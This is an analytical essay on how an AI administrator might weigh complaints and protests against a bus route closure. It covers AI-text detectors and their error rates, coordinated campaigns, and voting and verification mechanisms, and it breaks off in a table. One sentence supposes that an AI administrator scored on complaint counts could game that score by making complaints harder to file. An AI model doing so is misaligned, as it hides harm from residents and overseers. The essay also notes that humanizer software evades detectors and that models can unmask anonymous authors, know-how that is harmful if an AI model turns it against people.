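AI-text detectors have become very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. Those documents averaged 751 words, far more than a typical complaint, but a good detector can still work on short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written reviews averaging around 80 words. A free detector, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 31% of the Amazon reviews and 52% of the restaurant reviews.

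Jabarian and Imas recommend first capping the rate of false accusations, at say 0.5%, and then choosing the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit. Operators can easily exceed this cap by accident. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false positives from GPTZero, another detector, rose about tenfold when the analysis counted "mixed" texts and low-confidence calls as AI.

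Manipulators can run their text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to sound less like AI. Pangram still detected text rewritten by the humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tried, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that humanizing mostly eliminated Pangram's high scores for AI text. The 97% therefore applies to undisguised text. The owner could also avoid these detectors by hiring people to write.

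The greater problem is that many sincere people now write with AI. According to *Calls for greater transparency*, about 15% of the motions it studied from the UK Parliament's 2026 session contained some AI-assisted text, though real members submitted them. Desai and colleagues found that models can often detect when a person supplied the ideas and an AI the wording. That would help a rider who dictated her complaint to a chatbot, but the owner could also supply the ideas for fake complaints and have an AI write them.

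The same models could expose anonymous critics. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference from the text alone. Models rarely recognize people who have published little, so most riders are safe for now, but a local journalist or activist might not be, even if her credential hides her name.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of fake complaints and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. What a flag means depends on how many of the 10,000 complaints are fake:

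| Fake share | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flagged complaints that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 76%, as in Britain | 6,840 | 120 | 2% |

In every row, the detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real people. When fakes are rare, it flags more real people than fakes. An operator who deleted every flagged complaint would do well against an attack like the British one, but in an ordinary week would mostly delete real people's complaints.

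The operator can estimate the fake share from the number of flags. If F is the flagged share of all complaints, the fake share is

(F − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

With 670 flags, F is 6.7% and the estimate is 2%. This corrects the total without deciding which complaints are fake, but it is very sensitive to the detector's error rate. If the detector flags 3% of real people instead of 5%, the estimate from the same 670 flags rises to 4.3%, and the share of flagged complaints that come from real people drops from 73% to 43%.

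Even a very accurate AI-text detector is a poor test of whether a complaint comes from a real person, because real people also use chatbots to write. Suppose again that 2% of 10,000 complaints are fake, that AI wrote all of the fakes, and that 15% of real riders also had a chatbot write theirs. A detector that finds 97% of AI text would flag 194 fakes and about 1,430 complaints from real people, so 88% of the flagged complaints would be real.

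### Why coordination isn't proof of fakery

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for campaigns built around fake accounts. It uses "coordinated behavior" for any exceptional similarity in what people do, whether or not they are sincere. Detectors based on timing, wording and networks measure only similarity, so a bus drivers' union that gives its members a template and a deadline would set off most of them.

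The confusion between coordinated fakes and coordinated citizens is as old as the word "astroturf". In the usual story, a Texas senator who received a pile of letters favoring the alcohol industry said he could tell grass roots from Astroturf. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) points out that the story leaves unclear whether lobbyists sent the letters themselves or citizens signed and mailed letters the industry had written.

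Help from AI is an equally ambiguous sign of fakery. Consultation analysts at Global Research in New Zealand increasingly see people using ChatGPT to organize their ideas. The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, ran 144 comments from two technical FCC proceedings through the AI detector Pangram, which classed 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. One of the others came from a satellite company that seemed to have written its main arguments itself and used AI for the routine parts. Even fully AI-generated text can be sincere. Claude wrote all of the institute's post about these results, *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, from prompts by the institute's president. The two proceedings attracted mostly companies and trade groups, so these results are weak evidence about mass campaigns.

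### The dispute over "cyborg propaganda"

The hardest campaigns to classify combine real, willing people with centrally written AI text. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda". An organizer sends an instruction through an app, an AI writes a different message for each member in that person's style, and the members post them from their own accounts. The software can track which messages do well and adjust the next instruction. The paper cites reporting that LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for its users to post, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

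Critics object mainly to the hidden organizer. Readers believe that thousands of people reached the same view separately, when one person chose the subject, the argument and the timing. The members approve a message instead of writing one, and people who take their opinions from one source lack the independence that makes a crowd's judgment useful.

Defenders of coordinated messaging compare it to a labor union. They argue that advertisers and influencers already drown out ordinary people, who can be heard only if they act together, and that AI helps those who have a real grievance but write badly. In a dictatorship, releasing thousands of messages at once could protect dissidents whom the state would otherwise target one by one.

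Kunst and colleagues think the defense works only under four conditions. Poor groups must have access to the same tools as rich ones, members must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who pays, they must be able to change the text substantially, and the organizer must be identifiable and disclose its spending. They conclude that the commercial systems fail all four. Their evidence comes from a handful of companies and partly from those companies' own advertising, so this conclusion may be too harsh on some campaign apps. The conditions are still useful, because a riders' union that names its funders and lets members rewrite its template does much better on them than an app that the shopping-center owner secretly pays for.

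The main risk for an administrator is mistaking varied wording for independent evidence. If 5,000 riders each approve a message in an app, the administrator learns that 5,000 people were willing to tap a screen, much as it would from a petition. The differences in wording add nothing unless the riders supplied the details themselves. Detectors can't reliably identify this coordination because the accounts are genuine and every message is different. Kunst and colleagues therefore want governments to require the companies that run these apps to register and disclose their activities, as political action committees do.

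### What false accusations do

Politicians accuse real protesters of being fake, often without evidence. In October 2026 President Trump claimed that Democrats pay protesters $250. IBTimes UK's *Trump Accuses Democrats of Paying Protesters $250* (2026) describes the claim as unverified. Critics have also called the "No Kings" protests against him astroturfed. *No Kings?* (2026), from the survey project GenForward, argues that this charge doesn't fit the movement's scale and undermines its legitimacy.

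Mass payment of protesters is implausible because it would cost so much, which supports GenForward's findings. YouGov's *Democrats are more likely than Republicans to describe recent protests as peaceful* reports an October 2025 survey of 1,086 adult citizens in which 9% said they had been to a No Kings protest in the past year. That would be about 20 million people, and paying each of them $250 would cost $5 billion. Even if only a fifth of them really went, the cost would be $1 billion. These figures don't rule out the possibility that somebody paid a few protesters.

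In the same survey, 20% of respondents thought protesters are often paid, including 43% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats. Only 1% said anyone had ever paid them to protest. Some people who took money may not admit it, but the gap between the parties suggests that the belief depends more on politics than on experience.

Suspicion of foreign backing can hurt a movement. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes an experiment in which Americans and Canadians read about a fictional protest against an oil pipeline. Some were also told that intelligence agencies believed a foreign power had helped the protesters. In that group, the share who strongly favored arresting and restraining protesters was about 7 percentage points higher in the United States and 8 points higher in Canada. Even environmentalists turned against the protest.

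Participants in the experiment read an official finding of foreign help, which people may believe more readily than a politician's insult. An AI administrator's public statement that a protest is "probably fake" might be closer to the official finding than to the insult. If so, wrongly flagging a real protest would remove a rider's complaint from the total and could also turn her neighbors against the protest.

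### What to do with a flagged campaign

Suppose that the detector has flagged 670 complaints, of which 490 are real and 180 fake. The administrator doesn't know which are which.

| Treatment | Effect on the count | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes all 670 | The 490 real people |
| Discount | Counts each as 0.73 of a person | Real people lose about a quarter of their weight, and fakes keep the rest of theirs |
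| Ask senders to confirm | Counts those who reply | Real people who don't reply, and everyone else if fakes confirm |
| Record as one argument | Adds nothing to a head count | Large groups of real people, whose numbers no longer matter |

Deletion is the best way to handle a flood of obvious duplicates, but the worst way to handle a campaign that only might be fake. Caputo mentions a US air-quality rule that drew 700,000 comments. If nearly all of them were real, deleting the comments that a detector wrongly flagged, at a rate of 5%, would silence about 35,000 people. Deleting an entire campaign because part of it is fake is even worse, because it invites sabotage. Someone who wants the bus route to stay closed could send 200 clumsy fakes demanding that it reopen, and the administrator would delete the honest riders' complaints too.

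Discounting gives the right total, 490, if the administrator has estimated the fake share correctly. If it wrongly believes that 20% of complaints are fake, it will count each flagged complaint as 0.18 of a person and the whole group as only 122 people. It would also be telling 490 citizens, based on a statistical guess, that each of them counts for less than a full person.

Asking senders to confirm is the only one of these treatments that produces new evidence. It works well against impersonation if the city writes to an address it already has on record, since an AI could reply from an address supplied with the complaint. It doesn't work against people who were paid to complain, because they will confirm. How the city treats people who don't reply matters most. Only five of the 172 people contacted in Los Angeles replied, and at that rate a city that deleted every unconfirmed complaint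 would keep about 14 of the 490 real ones. It would do better to ask a random sample to confirm and use the result to correct the total, so that nobody's complaint is discarded because they missed a letter.

If the campaign is recorded as one argument, the owner gains nothing by sending it 5,000 times. This also directs attention to the substance of the comments. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from 558 sets of US rulemaking documents, found that language models reproduce the style and framing of public comments far better than their substance. An organizer can supply the substance himself, but he then has to make a claim that the city can check.

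The administrator could attach the estimated number of real supporters to the argument, with a margin of error, instead of dropping the number. That would be fairer to the union whose 5,000 members all sent the same letter. But the estimate would still be a count of people who agreed to complain, which is a poor guide to how many people the closure has harmed or how badly.

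## Weighing claims of severe harm when groups gain by exaggerating

The administrator can ask riders how badly the bus closure hurts them, but giving more weight to worse harm invites exaggeration.

Suppose five groups of riders each rate the harm to them out of 10, and the administrator uses the mean rating to decide how much replacement service to provide. Honest ratings would be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 4.6. If the fourth group claims 10, the mean rises to 5.6, but the median, or middle rating, stays at 4.

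But the median would also stay at 4 if the scale had no upper limit and the closure hurt the fifth group ten times as much. How far a rating lies above the middle doesn't affect the median, so the fourth group can't move it, and neither can people in desperate trouble.

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 (all honest) | 4.6 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 10, 9 (fourth group exaggerates) | 5.6 | 4 |
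| 2, 3, 4, 5, 90 (fifth group really suffers ten times as much) | 20.8 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 10, 10, 10 (three groups exaggerate) | 7 | 10 |

As the last row shows, the median resists exaggeration only when a minority of groups exaggerate. Whether a majority would do so depends on what the groups want. If each wants service to match its own harm, none can gain by misreporting to an administrator that uses the median. But if somebody else pays for the buses, each group may want as much service as it can get. Claiming 10 then never hurts a group, and all five might do it.

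### Why stated intensity can't count for much

If the administrator reopens the route for riders who report a harm of 8 but not for riders who report 3, every rider who wants the bus back will report 8. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, give the general argument. If a rule involves no chance and honesty is everyone's best strategy whatever the others do, then changing how strongly a person feels, without changing how she ranks the options, can't change the result. If it could, she would report whichever strength got her the option she ranks higher.

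Money would change this, because a person who overstated her harm might have to pay more. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) notes that without payments, anyone can double all their stated utilities for free, so doing so shouldn't give them more influence. But ignoring intensity sacrifices efficiency. According to *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023), an efficient rule has to add up people's scores, perhaps with different weights, which gives voters an incentive to exaggerate.

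For yes-or-no decisions, it hardly helps to require only that honesty be best on average, when everyone else is honest, even if the rule can leave some decisions to chance. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) assumes that people's stakes are independent of one another and that everyone knows how likely each level of stakes is. Under these assumptions, honesty is optimal only if each person's expected influence depends only on which side she takes. A rider who reports a harm of 9 must have the same effect, on average, as if she had reported 2.

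The administrator can still use what it knows about intensity from other sources. If nothing distinguishes the residents in advance, the best rule is to reopen the route when the share of residents in favor exceeds

U⁻ / (U⁺ + U⁻)

where U⁺ is the average benefit of reopening to people who favor it and U⁻ is the average loss to people who oppose it. If supporters gain three times as much as opponents lose, the threshold is one quarter, and 251 out of 1,000 residents can reopen the route. No resident can raise her own influence by exaggerating, provided that the averages don't come from the complaints themselves.

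Azrieli and colleagues found an exception when at least three people take part and their stakes differ in predictable ways. In their example, a project is equally likely to be worth +10 or −100 to each of two people, and +1 or −1 to a third. Among rules that treat everyone's reports alike and ignore intensity, the best is to require unanimity, which gives an expected total benefit of 2.625. A rule that also approves the project when the reports are 10, 10 and −1 raises this to 5.

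The improved rule is hard to defend in practice, though. The third person could try to block the project by reporting her loss of 1 as a loss of 100. To keep this exaggeration from helping her on average, the rule has to approve the project even when all three people report a loss of 100. The rule also depends on knowing the exact probabilities, and Azrieli and colleagues note that the exception disappears if honesty must be best whatever other people do.

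With three or more options, people can reveal something about how strong their preferences are by accepting risk. Ehlers and colleagues describe a rule that could apply to a rider who prefers full service to half service and half service to none. If the step from half to full matters more to her than the step from none to half, she gets a 25% chance of full service, 25% of half and 50% of none. Otherwise she gets a 75% chance of half service and 25% of none. She has no reason to lie, because answering truthfully gives her the lottery she prefers.

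This shows which improvement matters more to her, but not whether she suffers more than her neighbor. It also works only because the outcome jumps when her answer changes. Ehlers and colleagues proved that a rule must ignore intensity if honesty is always the best strategy and the outcome has to vary smoothly, in a sense they define, with stated intensity.

### Disturbance as a measure of harm in China

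Officials who distrust what people say may judge severity by what people do. China's petition system, *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), shows how this can encourage escalation. Citizens use it to bring grievances to government offices in writing or in person. The legal scholar Carl Minzner explained in *Xinfang* (2006) that higher authorities judged local officials partly by the number and size of the petitions that bypassed them. This gave petitioners a reason to gather a crowd and travel to the provincial capital or Beijing, and local officials a reason to stop them on the way.

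The political scientist Xi Chen argued in *The Power of "Troublemaking"* (2009) that disruptive tactics often helped petitioners get a response. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang, in *The Power of Instability* (2013), described local officials who bargained with protesters and bought temporary peace with cash. People summed up the lesson in a popular saying: a big disturbance brings a big solution, a small one brings a small solution, and no disturbance brings none.

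Many of these petitioners had serious grievances, so the studies are better evidence of escalation than of lying. They do not show what citizens would do under an AI, but an AI administrator that paid more attention to blocked roads than to letters would create the same incentive to escalate. It would learn less about riders too ill to block a road, and a group with a minor complaint could get help by causing a major disruption. Effort can make a protest more credible, but officials who reward disruption encourage people to burden others as well as themselves.

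The AI administrator might behave as local Chinese officials have. If the city judged it by how few people complained, it could improve its score by making complaints harder to file.

### Rationing strong claims

An administrator that makes many decisions can limit how often each person may claim severe harm. If people can make only a few such claims a year, they will want to save them for the decisions that hurt them most.

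Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, worked out how much this idea can achieve. In their simplest example, two people choose between two options. Each is equally likely to value one option over the other by −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a single decision, the best they can do is vote and flip a coin if they disagree. In a quarter of all cases, the coin decides between someone who cares a lot and someone who cares a little. Voting therefore achieves only six-sevenths of the improvement over always flipping a coin that would be possible if both were known to be honest.

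When 20 such decisions are linked, each person must report −2 on five of them, −1 on five, 1 on five and 2 on five, and the mechanism treats the reports as true. Someone who reports a 2 where her real value is 1 must report a 1 on another decision, perhaps one where her real value is 2. She would then win more often on the issue she cares less about and less often on the one she cares more about, so she wouldn't gain by exaggerating.

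Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as more decisions are linked, the results approach those of an efficient rule applied to honest reports. The theorem covers any efficient rule and any number of people, but it requires each person's stakes in one decision to be independent of their stakes in the others and of everyone else's stakes. The designer also has to know how often each level of stakes occurs.

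The quotas force some honest people to lie, because nobody's year matches the average exactly. With 20 decisions and a quota of five, a person will typically have about 1.5 too many or too few cases at any given level. With 100 decisions and a quota of 25, the gap is about 3.5, a smaller share of the total. In general, the loss compared with full efficiency shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so halving the loss takes four times as many decisions. The original definition of "approximately truthful" set too tight a bound on these forced lies, and Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected it in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*.

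For a city, the independence assumption causes more trouble than the forced lies. A poor neighborhood may lose its bus, clinic and library in the same year. Its residents would use up their strong claims on the first two and have none left for the third, while residents of a comfortable neighborhood would have to present some minor annoyances as severe.

The protection against collusion makes this worse. When three or more people take part, Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism checks whether their reports match more often than they would if their stakes were independent. If they do, it replaces some of the reports with random ones. This removes the gain from coordinated lying, but riders who depend on the same bus and clinic would also fail the test, because the same failures really do harm them all.

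The shopping-center owner would also find ways around the ration. If he could invent residents, each would have a new set of strong claims, so rationing requires the same identity checks as counting people. He could also pay real residents who don't care about the bus to use a strong claim on it. Residents who expect to need that claim later would ask for more money than those who don't, so rationing at least raises the price of buying claims.

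### Checking only the claims that decide the outcome

The administrator can investigate claims that rest on facts. Checking every claim would be expensive, but *Costly verification in collective decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) describes a way to keep people honest while checking only a few claims.

In their mechanism, each participant either casts a baseline vote of fixed weight for or against a change, or makes a specific claim about how much the change matters. The administrator subtracts the cost of checking from each claim, then adds up all the weights, counting opponents' weights as negative. The change goes ahead if the total is positive. The administrator checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the claimant's side won but would have lost if she had cast a baseline vote instead.

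Suppose three groups oppose reopening the route and two support it. Each baseline vote counts as −2 or +2, so the total is −6 + 4 = −2 and the route stays closed. If one supporting group claims that reopening is worth 6 to it, the claim counts as 5, which is 6 minus 1 for the check. The total becomes −6 + 2 + 5 = +1, and the administrator checks the claim because it would reverse the decision. The route reopens if the claim is true and otherwise stays closed.

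The group has no reason to lie, even though the administrator never fines it. A false claim can help the group only if it changes the decision, but that triggers a check, and the group ends up with the closed route it would have had anyway.

The administrator subtracts the cost of a check because it will have to check the claim if it proves decisive. A claim of 4 would count as 3, leaving the total at −1, so the administrator would keep the route closed without checking. Small claims aren't worth making, since with these numbers a group that values reopening at 3 or less does at least as well with a baseline vote.

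Erlanson and Kleiner proved that, under their assumptions, no other mechanism gives the decision maker a better expected result after subtracting the cost of the checks. They assume that participants' stakes are independent, money can't change hands, and a check always reveals the truth. They suggest the European Commission could apply the same principle to mergers. Companies often claim that a merger will make them more efficient, and the Commission could first work out which claims would change its decision, then verify only those.

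The mechanism is much weaker against organized groups, as a second false claim shows:

| What the two supporting groups do | Total | Claims the administrator checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cast baseline votes | −2 | None | Closed |
| One claims 4 | −1 | None | Closed |
| One claims 6 | +1 | That claim | Reopens if the claim is true |
| Both claim 6 | +4 | None | Reopens, even if both claims are false |

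In the last row, replacing either claim with a baseline vote would leave the total at +1. Neither claim is decisive alone, so the administrator checks neither. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that honesty is best for a group acting alone, but two groups that coordinate can gain by lying.

An administrator could close this gap by asking whether claims are decisive together. It would check one of the two claims, and if that one proved false, the total would fall to +1 and the other would become decisive. But the problem grows with the number of people. Among 5,000 riders, hardly any claim can be decisive on its own, so an organizer could get all of them to exaggerate without triggering a check. The original mechanism suits a few groups with separate interests better than a mass campaign, for which the administrator would have to check some claims at random.

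#### When checks miss lies

Real investigations sometimes miss lies. Erlanson and Kleiner also studied checks that expose a lie only with probability p and otherwise accept the claim. Lying then becomes tempting, because a liar wins if she goes undetected and is no worse off if caught than if she had been honest. To deter her, the administrator must sometimes check claims on the winning side that weren't decisive, so that a liar risks losing a decision she would have won honestly.

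Even with constant checking, a claim can safely have only limited influence. If a supporter with the weakest case gets her way with probability q, and checks catch a lie with probability p, then no claim, however severe, can safely give a supporter more than a q/(1 − p) chance. Suppose q is 20%. If checks catch half of all lies, the most severe true claim can raise the chance of reopening to only 40%. If they catch 20%, the limit is 25%, so a claim of severe harm counts for little more than one of mild annoyance.

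The administrator also has to keep paying for checks that find nothing. In the model, everyone is honest because they expect to be checked, so each check looks like a waste of money. If the administrator stopped checking after a hundred true claims, it would soon receive false ones.

### AI systems trained on strategic feedback

Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem when they train a model on people's judgments. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single misreporting participant can ruin the result. They also give a small example of how a person gains by lying, which is easy to restate in terms of bus plans.

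One resident cares only about how often buses run, and another only about how much of the city they cover. Plan A scores 0.5 on both. Plan B scores 0.75 on frequency and zero on coverage. If both residents are honest, Plan A gives a total benefit of 1 and Plan B gives 0.75, so an AI that maximizes the total chooses Plan A.

The first resident now pretends that wide coverage hurts him as much as frequent buses help him. Plan A appears worth nothing to him, so its apparent total drops to 0.5. The AI switches to Plan B, which raises his real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the other resident's from 0.5 to zero. He invented a harm from something his neighbor needed, without overstating how much he wanted frequent buses.

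Their remedy estimates each person's preferences, takes the median separately for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The guarantee holds only if the AI can adjust every feature independently. A city with a fixed transport budget usually can't, because running more buses on one route leaves less money for the rest. The guarantee also requires the median preference to approach the average as more people take part, which won't happen when a closure devastates a few people and mildly annoys everyone else.

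The method also needs a great deal of data, far more than a rider who complains once provides. The bound on what a person can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound on lost performance includes an estimation error that grows with the number of people. With ten times as many people, each has to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that error constant.

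Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel. For each choice the AI will face, their mechanism records only which of two actions each person prefers. It then combines these votes so that an action never becomes less likely when somebody switches to supporting it. One version follows the preference of a randomly chosen person on each question. They also show that a single model can reproduce this random selection, at least approximately, by varying its answers.

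They found that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to this rule if people answer consistently and the training questions resemble those the AI will later face. Under those conditions, nobody has a reason to lie. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who analyzed methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and use those estimates to choose a policy. Those methods let people exaggerate how strongly they feel, which they can't do when voting for one of two answers.

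*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research by Siththaranjan and colleagues finding that when training ignores relevant differences between the people who give feedback, it works like a Borda count, a voting method that gives options points according to their rank. People can then gain by misreporting. The survey lists collecting richer feedback as one defense. This may help an AI understand honest people who disagree, but it also gives strategic people more to misreport.

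Ignoring how strongly people are affected can be disastrous for a minority. Suppose that closing the route saves 999 residents $10 each and costs one resident $100,000. An AI that does what a randomly chosen resident prefers would close the route 99.9% of the time, even though the loss is about ten times the combined savings. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, following a random person's preference achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible welfare.

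The loss was limited in the four sets of human choices studied, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. None contained a small group with very strong preferences against a nearly indifferent majority. This is only mildly reassuring for an administrator that learns from protest, because in most of those questions people decided what should happen to others, whereas people often protest because a policy hurts them much more than it helps anyone else.

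A designer can protect such a minority by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, a floor protected those whom the other methods harmed, but it lowered average welfare, mainly because protecting a few people greatly reduced the welfare of others. The calculation infers preferences from people's own answers, so a group could try to get the extra weight by answering as those few did. A designer who sets a floor therefore needs evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the claimant's word.

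### Grievances that nobody can check

Checking a claim is useful only if the information is worth more than the check costs. Erlanson and Kleiner give a formula for the best baseline weights when there are two participants. If a supporter's benefit from reopening is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and a check costs c, the formula implies that she should make a specific claim only if her benefit exceeds √(20c). Otherwise, she casts a baseline vote worth √(20c) − c.

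| Cost of a check | Smallest benefit worth claiming | Baseline weight | Supporters with a claim worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 86% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 37% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0% |

Once a check costs as much as the average benefit, the administrator should stop asking about severity and count every supporter as average.

The mechanism can also favor people whose lives are well documented. A hospital can confirm a dialysis appointment in minutes, but a cleaner who works for cash may have no contract to prove that she lost her job when the bus stopped. Erlanson and Kleiner's rule subtracts the cost of checking each participant's claim, so the cleaner's claim would count for less than an office worker's claim of the same loss. Their model also assumes that a check costs the claimant nothing, but the cleaner might lose a day's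 pay collecting evidence. The administrator could reduce this bias by paying for her time and accepting testimony from neighbors or clients, though that would make false claims easier.

Some grievances don't depend on facts of this sort. Residents of a neglected neighborhood may object that the city closed their route without consulting them, and feel that it has humiliated them again. The administrator can check whether anyone held a meeting and whether the neighborhood has lost more service than others. But it can't measure the humiliation, and finding that nobody lost a job wouldn't answer the complaint. Erlanson and Kleiner limit their approach to private information based on hard facts, so it doesn't cover the humiliation.

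If the AI gave such claims extra weight without checking them, it would invite abuse, because the shopping-center owner's campaign could switch its complaint from lost jobs to dignity. But ignoring them would imply to residents that only measurable suffering matters. A baseline vote avoids both mistakes, though it gives deep humiliation the same weight as mild irritation.

Rationed claims can work somewhat better here, because they require no proof. A resident who uses one of her few strong claims on an insult can't use it on something else, so her choice is some evidence of how much the insult matters to her. It is much weaker evidence if the closure is the only city decision she expects to care about all year.

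## Checking protest against samples and evidence that organizers cannot choose

Head counts, tools for detecting fakes, and claims of severe harm all depend on who comes forward, and organizers can influence that. The shopping-center owner can recruit people to complain, but he has much less influence over a random sample of residents or a clinic's record of missed appointments. An administrator can check what a protest seems to show against evidence that the administrator selects. Knowledge of these checks comes from pollsters and human governments, so applying it to an AI is an extrapolation.

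### Random surveys

Suppose the city has a million residents. It picks addresses at random, writes to them, and gets 1,000 answers to a question about reopening the route. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The number of complaints isn't in this formula, so the owner could send five million fake ones without making the survey less accurate. Paying real people would hardly help him either. If he secretly paid 5,000 residents before the city drew its sample, about five of them would be among the 1,000 who answered, and they would change the share in favor by at most half a point.

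Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes how the large US polling organization picks people at random from a list of home addresses, contacts them by mail and doesn't let anyone volunteer. Its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, estimates that a cheat with a few AI-run accounts could earn $30,000 a month from online surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 from Pew's. Someone using such accounts to fake protest would want a particular result rather than the money, but random selection obstructs them too.

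Surveys like this are expensive. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). The owner's 5,000 fake complaints would cost him only about $2,500.

Many people also don't answer. The survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, but its cumulative response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or dropped out. Residents whom the city selects still decide whether to reply to its letter. If opinion is evenly divided and 4% of supporters reply but only 3% of opponents, 57% of the answers will favor reopening. That 7-point error is more than twice the margin, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

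An organizer could cause such an imbalance by running ads that ask supporters to look out for the letter. The city can make this harder by asking about several services at once and not mentioning the bus on the invitation. It can also weight the answers to match the population's age, neighborhood and bus use.

### Citizens' assemblies

Most residents have probably never thought about the bus route, and a survey records whatever opinion they have when the letter arrives. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents spend several days hearing evidence, questioning witnesses and discussing the choice before making a recommendation. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Organizers typically write to thousands of addresses, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex and area.

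An assembly can show what residents would want if they knew more about the costs and the harm. It measures current opinion poorly, because a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points. It also takes months, and the city has to pay for members' time and travel.

People who agree to give up several days may differ from those who don't. Whoever picks the witnesses can also steer the result, so an AI that closed the route should not choose them or write the briefing. The members are also few enough for the owner to lobby or bribe, especially if the city publishes their names.

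### Inspections and service records

If riders complain that they can't reach the clinic, the city can check whether patients are missing appointments. Suppose missed appointments rose from 8% to 14% among patients who live along the route and from 8% to 9% among other patients. The extra five points are a rough estimate of the closure's effect, provided nothing else changed along the route. An inspector could also make the journey unannounced and time it.

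Where records exist, this check takes little effort, and the clinic can protect privacy by releasing only totals. Unlike a check on one decisive claim, it doesn't require any individual to prove her story.

Records can still mislead. If patients stop booking appointments they can't get to, missed appointments will fall while the harm grows. The department that closed the route may also control the records. The administrator's initial estimate of a 20% chance of harm came from ridership data, so looking at the same data again would add no new evidence.

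### Five answers in a thousand

Random surveys are weakest at measuring severe harm to a small group, which is where protest matters most. Suppose the closure causes severe hardship for 5,000 residents, or 0.5% of the city. A survey with 1,000 answers would include about five of them, but could easily include two or nine by chance. If it included exactly five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16% to 1.16% of residents, or 1,600 to 11,600 people.

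Careless answers make this worse. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) cites an earlier Pew study that asked 16 yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon characteristics. In randomly recruited panels, between 1% and 2% of people said yes to at least ten, compared with 8% in surveys that anyone could join. If 1% of the city's respondents carelessly tick "severe hardship", they will add ten false reports to the five real ones. An assembly of 100 would do no better, since it would have a 61% chance of including nobody from the affected group.

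The solution is to oversample, or draw more people from a small group than its share of the population. Suppose 10,000 residents regularly used the route, and the 5,000 who suffer severely are all among them. The city gets 500 answers from these riders and 500 from everyone else. About 250 of the riders report severe hardship, which gives an estimate of 5,000 people, plus or minus about 440. In any citywide total, the city weights the riders' answers down to their 1% share of the population. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly oversampled in a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults.

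To oversample bus riders, the city needs a list of them, such as fare-card records, which leave out riders who pay cash. The city also has to know which group to look for. Some housebound patients may never take the bus but depend on care workers who do. A sample of riders would miss these patients, and the city might not think of them until somebody complained.

A few dozen complaints could reveal this problem as well as 5,000 could. The administrator would use protest to decide whom to ask, so the content of the complaints would matter more than their number. The owner could still get the city to question a group that isn't suffering, but he couldn't supply that group's answers.

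### Letting protest start an inquiry

This suggests a rule with two stages. Protest triggers an inquiry, and the inquiry's findings determine whether the policy changes.

The rule can reduce both kinds of error. The table uses the first bus example, with a 30% chance of a fake campaign, and two assumptions. An inquiry reaches the wrong conclusion 10% of the time, whether or not the closure is harmful, and 95% of harmful closures and 40% of harmless ones draw at least 1,000 complaints, including fake ones. In the last column, 20 of every 100 closures are harmful.

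| Rule | Harmless closures wrongly reversed | Harmful closures missed | Inquiries per 100 closures |
|---|---|---|---|
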